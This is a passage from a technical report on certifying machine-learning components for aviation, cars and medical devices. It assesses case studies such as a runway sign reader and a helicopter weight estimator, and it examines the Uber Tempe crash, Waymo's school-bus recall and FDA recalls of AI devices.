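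The developers required the system to find 95% of signs, a number they say they chose arbitrarily. They call this measure precision, but it is the share of real signs found, so false detections don't lower it. Most other design choices were open. The developers generated images with a flight simulator at four airports, shrank them to 128 by 128 pixels to save computing time, and chose four of the training settings by trying many combinations.

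They also counted the training images as part of the high-level requirements, so each added image changed the requirements. Colleagues reviewed the images for accuracy and consistency. The set grew from 100 to 500 images because the network kept falling short on the test data. The researchers examined each failure, found misplaced boxes and conditions with too few images, fixed these problems and retrained the network.

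The developers repeatedly corrected the network using test results. This is good engineering, but it means the test set no longer gives an independent measure of performance, so the final score of over 99% probably overstates the network's performance on new images.

Fifty real frames from online cockpit videos were better evidence, but the reported score combines them with the simulated images, so it doesn't show how the network did on real ones. Confirming the 95% target with 95% confidence takes 59 independent images with no errors, so even a perfect result on 50 would fall just short. The researchers later used the 50 frames for further training, so these can't test the final network.

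The study also left out a formal safety assessment and any test on aircraft hardware. The missing safety assessment matters more here because it left untested the procedure best suited to late design choices, which is sending derived requirements to the safety assessors, as DO-178C requires. All of the network's requirements counted as derived because it belonged to no real aircraft.

### Collins Aerospace's altitude adviser

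Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude to a pilot. A conventional algorithm can do this but needs a lot of computing, so Collins replaced it with a small neural network. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that such a harmless function was chosen deliberately. It is level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so Collins and the FAA could work out what evidence a network needs without exposing anyone to much risk.

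Collins began with a white paper that described the network and the conditions in which it should work. The paper also covered how the company had collected and selected the training data, which tools and settings it had used, and how well the network had met its requirements in tests. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a means of compliance, and the FAA approved an issue paper recording it. The agreement applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which set minimum standards for types of aircraft equipment.

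The existing algorithm probably made the case for certification much easier to make. Engineers can run it on any number of flights and compare its answers with the network's, so they don't need human labels or a theory of what makes an altitude good. The design choices made during development then mainly affect how closely the network copies the algorithm, which is easy to measure.

The agreement covers only the method and doesn't show that the product complies. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, give no accuracy figures and don't say which design choices changed during development.

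### Airbus Helicopters' weight estimator

Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so crews add up the empty weight, fuel, people and cargo to get a deliberately pessimistic estimate. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) describe a network that estimates take-off weight from 14 measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power, recorded over about 12 seconds. A better estimate could improve terrain warnings and show when parts need replacing. They assume level C, one level above that of the other two aviation projects, but no safety assessment has assigned it.

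In an earlier paper, the same team trained a model and reported its accuracy without detailed requirements for the component. Valot and colleagues wrote those requirements afterwards. The table shows the two accuracy limits and the results on 2,110 test samples.

| Measure | Limit | Result | Worst value at 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average error, as a share of maximum take-off weight | Below 3% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
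| Share of the variation in weight that the model explains | Above 80% | 84.9% | 82.8% |

The network passes comfortably, but this is weak evidence when the developers already knew roughly how well the model performed. Passing would be stronger evidence if somebody had derived the 3% limit from the error a terrain warning system can tolerate, as Pai did for missed "No Entry" signs.

The average error can also be low when a few estimates are badly wrong. An estimator that is wrong by 1% on 98 take-offs and by 15% on two has an average error of 1.3%. The second limit penalises large errors more heavily, but it is also an average. Neither limit distinguishes overestimates from underestimates. If the estimated weight is too low, a warning system may overestimate how fast the helicopter can climb. Today's pessimistic figure protects against this.

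A certifier would also want to know where the true weights came from and how accurate that source is. Without a weight sensor, they must come from another source, such as loading records.

The first of two notable late decisions was a derived requirement that the component mark its output as invalid when flight measurements fall in a region where the team had little data or the model did badly. This is a sensible way to handle a weakness discovered in training, and the team wrote it down as a requirement, which SMIRK's developers did not do with their 10-metre limit. Its value depends on how many take-offs it excludes, because a component that marked its output as invalid on every difficult flight would score well but be of little use.

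The engineers made the second decision while converting the network for the aircraft's computer. The original network used functions that were slow to compute and could produce values too large for the hardware, so the engineers replaced them with simpler ones that keep values between 0 and 1. They acknowledge that this changes the network's behaviour, and that the network may need more training to meet its accuracy limits again.

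They then required the version on the aircraft's computer to give exactly the same output as the trained model. Eight of nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format met this requirement. The ninth used an instruction that rounds differently, and a stricter compiler setting fixed the mismatch. The evidence that the two versions match is strong.

Airbus also stores the weights in a separate data file, so that it can retrain the model without changing the code. Dmitriev and colleagues had rejected this approach because DO-178C requires developers to verify all the behaviour that such a file produces, which they considered impossible for a large network. Valot and colleagues partly address this objection by proving that the calculations stay within safe numerical ranges as long as the weights stay within stated limits. The proof rules out overflow but does not cover accuracy, so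 each retrained file would still need new accuracy tests.

Valot and colleagues call their results a good starting point for certification. A second network, meant to recognise unfamiliar flights, still has to be developed alongside the estimator. It uses unsupervised learning, which the draft industry standard doesn't yet cover.

### Approvals so far

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, several manufacturers had applied to EASA for approval of learned components, and they expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether EASA has granted any. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that the agency's general rules were still a first proposal in November 2025, but EASA could have approved individual products under special conditions before those rules were final.

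The clearest public milestone is therefore the FAA's agreement with Collins. The agency has also supported work on more critical functions, but as research rather than approval. It flight-tested a neural network from Daedalean that guides small aircraft to a runway. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) explains that the project was meant to determine whether the system could serve as a backup when GPS fails, and whether the W-shaped process could meet the FAA's aims for future policy. In July 2026 the FAA published a report by GE researchers, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), about a learned system at level A, where a failure could be catastrophic.

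### What the successful cases have in common

| Case | Level | Source of the right answers | Can a person disregard the output? | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SMIRK | None for a real car (simulator only) | The simulator | Not when it brakes needlessly | Real roads |
| Runway sign reader | D | The simulator, plus 50 frames labelled by hand | Yes, the pilot sees the signs | The final network on new real images |
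| Altitude adviser | D | Probably the algorithm it replaces | Yes | No published accuracy |
| Weight estimator | C (assumed) | Data from helicopters in service | Partly, since a pilot may not notice a missing warning | Large individual errors |

Low criticality helped these certification cases the most. The argument for the sign reader explicitly relies on some objectives not applying at level D. The sign reader and the altitude adviser are level D largely because a person can disregard their output, so that is not really a separate advantage. The sign reader would no longer qualify for level D if it controlled the brakes.

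Easy access to correct answers also helped. A simulator provides the position of every pedestrian, and an algorithm can compute the best altitude for any flight. There is no equivalent source of correct answers for a camera on a real street, which is why the results for SMIRK transfer so poorly to a real car. The weight estimator is the most encouraging case in this respect, because people can measure weight even if the aircraft can't.

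All four tasks were narrow, so it is hard to say how much their narrowness mattered. Even a narrow task took a lot of work, though. SMIRK only had to handle a single pedestrian on an empty road, but it still required the 34 documents and datasets that AMLAS prescribes.

Four cases are too few to separate these factors, especially since all four were reported as successes and companies have little reason to publish failed attempts. Submitting the sign reader to one authority at both level D and level C would be more informative, because only the use would change.

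### Developers as their own assessors

In three of the four cases, the people who built the component also judged the evidence. SMIRK had independent testers, but three of the paper's authors decided that the final system tests had passed. The FAA judged the altitude adviser as an outsider, but that case has the least public evidence, and the case with the most evidence never went before a regulator.

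Such accounts show that a team can produce the required documents, and they help the next team that has to, but they are weak evidence that an authority would accept the result or that the product is safe. Developers also tend to check the weaknesses they already know about. For example, Borg and colleagues examined children closely because they had identified size as a concern, but the larger problem within the required range involved a man in work clothes.

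Anyone can find that problem from the published tables, which is a strong argument for openness. This openness also makes SMIRK convenient for testing assessors. A regulator could give the safety case to several independent teams and count how many notice the construction worker, the two different limits for five-frame sequences and the unchecked 10 metres.

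## Accidents, recalls and field performance

The developers of SMIRK and the runway sign reader reported on their own systems' performance. After an accident or a recall, outsiders investigate, and the company may have to hand over its data. In the best-documented cases, choices that the requirements left open contributed to harm, though the clearest examples are rules that engineers wrote by hand. No case here firmly links harm to an unrecorded choice about training, partly because the public records contain little about training.

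### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system and an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and that Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks contributed.

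The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its label switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Whenever the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane and that an "other" object would stay still. Even the right label might not have been enough, because the software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only by tracking their movement while consistently classifying them as a pedestrian.

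The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back braking for one second without warning the operator. Uber told investigators it had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent, needless manoeuvres. The software also limited how hard the car could brake, and if braking within that limit couldn't prevent a crash, it didn't brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

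The recorded speeds give a rough idea of how much these choices mattered. Within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was about 46 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash, so a correct prediction then could have narrowly prevented it. The car was about 22 metres away when the software recognised the emergency. Police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so full braking might not have prevented the collision, but it would have made the impact much slower.

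| Design choice | Learned or hand-written? | Effect in the crash | Change afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How to classify objects | Almost certainly learned | The woman was never labelled a pedestrian | A later version labelled her correctly in simulation |
| Discard an object's past positions when its label changes | Apparently hand-written | The software could not tell that she was crossing | It keeps the positions |
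| Expect no crossing away from a crosswalk | Apparently hand-written | A correct label would have helped less | It treats such a crossing as possible |
| Wait one second before emergency braking | Hand-written | The car travelled another 19 metres | Uber removed the delay |
| Never brake hard just to soften a crash | Hand-written | The car hit her at nearly full speed | It brakes hard in such cases |
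| Switch off Volvo's own automatic braking | Engineering decision, no learning involved | The car lost a backup | Volvo's braking stays on |

The second column is partly inference, because the NTSB mentions machine learning only in general terms. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives two technical reasons for the last row. Volvo's radars used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the car's brake module could not select between commands from two systems. Uber solved both problems after the crash. In a reconstruction on a closed track, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

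### Which explanation fits Tempe?

Developers may have failed to record a harmful design choice, or recorded it but misjudged it. The system may instead have met a condition that nobody foresaw.

Before the Tempe crash, people at Uber had evidently foreseen that pedestrians would cross away from crosswalks, but the prediction software made no allowance for it. Uber's training course used motorised dummies and taught operators to look out for such pedestrians. Operators met them routinely, and Uber's cars had driven the route where the crash happened about 50,000 times. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated the risk.

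Uber knowingly chose the braking delay, and the choice turned out to be wrong. Uber could explain the delay, although the NTSB doesn't say whether anyone had written down the reason before the crash. The delay was safe only if the operator was alert. In autumn 2017, Uber reduced the crew from two people to one, who then had to both watch the road and log unusual events. In aviation, the delay would count as a derived requirement, and the safety assessors who had approved it would have had good reason to reassess it when the crew changed.

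The public evidence fits all three explanations for the wrong labels. Uber's labelling rules may not have covered people pushing bicycles, or may have told annotators to call them cyclists. The training data may also have contained too few examples of them at night. The Vehicle Automation Report describes the software in detail but doesn't mention training data or labelling rules. The role of the missing crosswalk is also unclear. In one passage the NTSB gives it as a reason the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, but elsewhere it says the system could identify pedestrians and merely didn't expect them to cross there.

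Uber tested its changes by running the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The new version identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have braked in time. This is weak evidence of general improvement, because the engineers already knew the case they had to solve. Uber also reported that removing the delay had not caused more false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash.

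Specifying what a learned component should do remained difficult. In *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop* (June 2019), Kenner, then Uber's director of product safety engineering for self-driving cars, named identifying requirements for AI as one of the main safety challenges.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for school buses with flashing red lights and then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to an interaction between an existing feature, which kept cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, and a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus and moved the car forward.

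Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

Waymo traced the fault to a particular release and a particular change, so a missing record is an unlikely explanation. Waymo had anticipated stopped school buses, but apparently not how better or merely different predictions would affect a feature that had worked until then. A reviewer who looked at either feature separately might have found nothing wrong. Testing every new release on recorded encounters with school buses would have been more likely to expose the problem. The recall record doesn't show whether the new prediction method was learned, although machine learning is a common way to predict what other road users will do.

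The record also states that installation of the fix began "following successful validation", but it omits the number of test cases, the pass mark, and whether the tests took place in simulation or on the road. Waymo claimed that its mid-November updates had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*.

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses after the November update. One case, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause from the recalled fault, according to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped for a bus in Austin, Texas, and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The update could have fixed the recalled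 fault completely without preventing this incident.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo said it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

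The fix may have worked even though most incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months. If the fix halved the rate of incidents and NHTSA counted cases over the next six months of school, 60% of the incidents would still come after the fix. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus before and after the update. The total distance driven, which GovTech put at over 100 million miles by July 2025, is a poor substitute because most of those miles involved no school bus.

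### Recalls of AI medical devices

The newest study of medical recalls, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), covers 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), and half of these recalls came within 458 days of authorisation.

The recall rate was 2.6% for the 505 devices with a reported clinical study, 7.8% for the 218 without one, and 7.2% for the 180 whose public documents were unclear on this. The differences shrink after adjustment for other device features. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, Ren and colleagues estimate a one-year recall risk of 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without.

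The study estimates that missing information is associated with a 39% higher risk of recall, but the 95% interval runs from 16% lower to about 250% higher, so there may be no effect. It still concludes that the risk is higher because it had set a lenient standard, requiring only an 80% probability of any increase.

Hardware made a much bigger difference to recall rates. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, but 2.1% of standalone software. A company may recall a scanner because of a faulty motor, even if the scanner's neural network works.

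The recalled devices most often had problems with how people used them (12 devices), the software (11) and the output (10). Ren and colleagues say that use-related problems most often triggered recalls, but their data show only that 12 recalled devices had such problems on file. Those problems may not have been the reason for the recalls.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger link. The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (interval 1.6 to 4.7). Lee and colleagues counted 60 recalled devices out of 950, and 43% of the 182 recall events came within a year of clearance. Ren and colleagues counted 43 recalled devices in data that ended only about three months earlier, so the difference probably comes partly from how each team matched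 recalls to devices. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm Lee and colleagues' figures.

*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) is the best source on the stated causes of recalls. Of 162 recalls of AI devices, 42% had "software design" as their root cause, and manufacturers were still investigating another 23%. None of the FDA's categories in the study refers to training data, labels or model selection, so a recall caused by a bad labelling rule would probably fall under "software design", as would one caused by a misplaced decimal point in ordinary code. Chen and colleagues add that manufacturers provide most of the analysis of causes.

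These recalls therefore cannot be sorted into the three explanations. If deleting blurred photographs made the imaginary retinal network fail on patients with cataracts, the recall entry could look the same whether the developers forgot to record the deletion, recorded it but misjudged its effect, or never thought about cataracts.

### Why recall counts are weak evidence

Many failures never appear in the statistics. Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, 22 had no matching report in either of the two collections of safety problems they searched. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that the manufacturer didn't label as recalls, so their data may omit a company that quietly replaces a bad model. If a network and a radiologist both overlook the same tumour, the hospital and the manufacturer may never learn of the mistake.

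Chance also affects which failures are discovered. Media reports prompted the federal investigation of Waymo, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. A car that fails to yield to a pedestrian usually leaves no such evidence.

Recall counts also don't account for how much a device is used. A device with ten known errors in a million scans has a far better record than one with five in 10,000, even though it has more errors. Differences in use may partly explain why publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Such companies probably sell to more hospitals, so their devices have more opportunities to fail and more people use them who could notice a failure. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from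 investors may lead to hasty launches, but their data can't distinguish this explanation from wider use.

A recall can be a sign of good monitoring. Waymo recalled its software before any known collision, but a company that checked its fleet less carefully might have missed the fault and issued no recall. The new United Nations rules require monitoring of vehicles in use, which should make reporting more consistent, but regulators will still need figures for how often each situation arises.

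### Records that would tell the explanations apart

Uber's logs from the Tempe crash showed, to a tenth of a second, each change in how the system classified the pedestrian. Investigators could identify the component that failed from these logs, but they would also have needed development records to explain why it failed. The table shows what they might find if the cause was how annotators labelled people pushing bicycles, or a lack of such people in the data.

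| Explanation | Evidence in the training data | Evidence in the documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A choice nobody recorded | Annotators consistently labelled people pushing bicycles as cyclists | The labelling guide doesn't mention them |
| A recorded choice that was wrong | The same labels | A dated entry in the guide says to label them as cyclists, and why |
| A condition nobody foresaw | Hardly any images of people pushing bicycles | No hazard log, test plan or data requirement mentions them |

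To fill in such a table, investigators would need the training images and labels, every earlier version of the labelling guide, and dated hazard logs and test results. Someone may have foreseen a hazard without writing it down, so missing documents are hard to interpret, and investigators should look beyond the engineering files. In Tempe, the best evidence that Uber had foreseen the hazard was a training course for operators.

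They would also need the exact model that was running, the sensor data it received, and the previous version for comparison. If the previous version handles the same data correctly, the fault probably arose in the update, as it did at Waymo. To test whether the labels caused the failure, engineers could correct them, retrain the network and see if it recognises the woman. They should repeat this using several random seeds for both the old and the corrected labels, since a single retrained network might succeed by luck.

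For a medical device, the equivalent records are the patient's image, the version of the model, its output and the eventual diagnosis. Investigators would also need to know how many patients the device had examined, both overall and in the group where it failed.

Companies may be reluctant to hand over such detailed records for fear of liability, which is already a concern for SMIRK's partners. American law bars the use of NTSB accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Similar protection for development records might make companies more willing to share them with investigators, but it could also make it harder for victims to prove their case.
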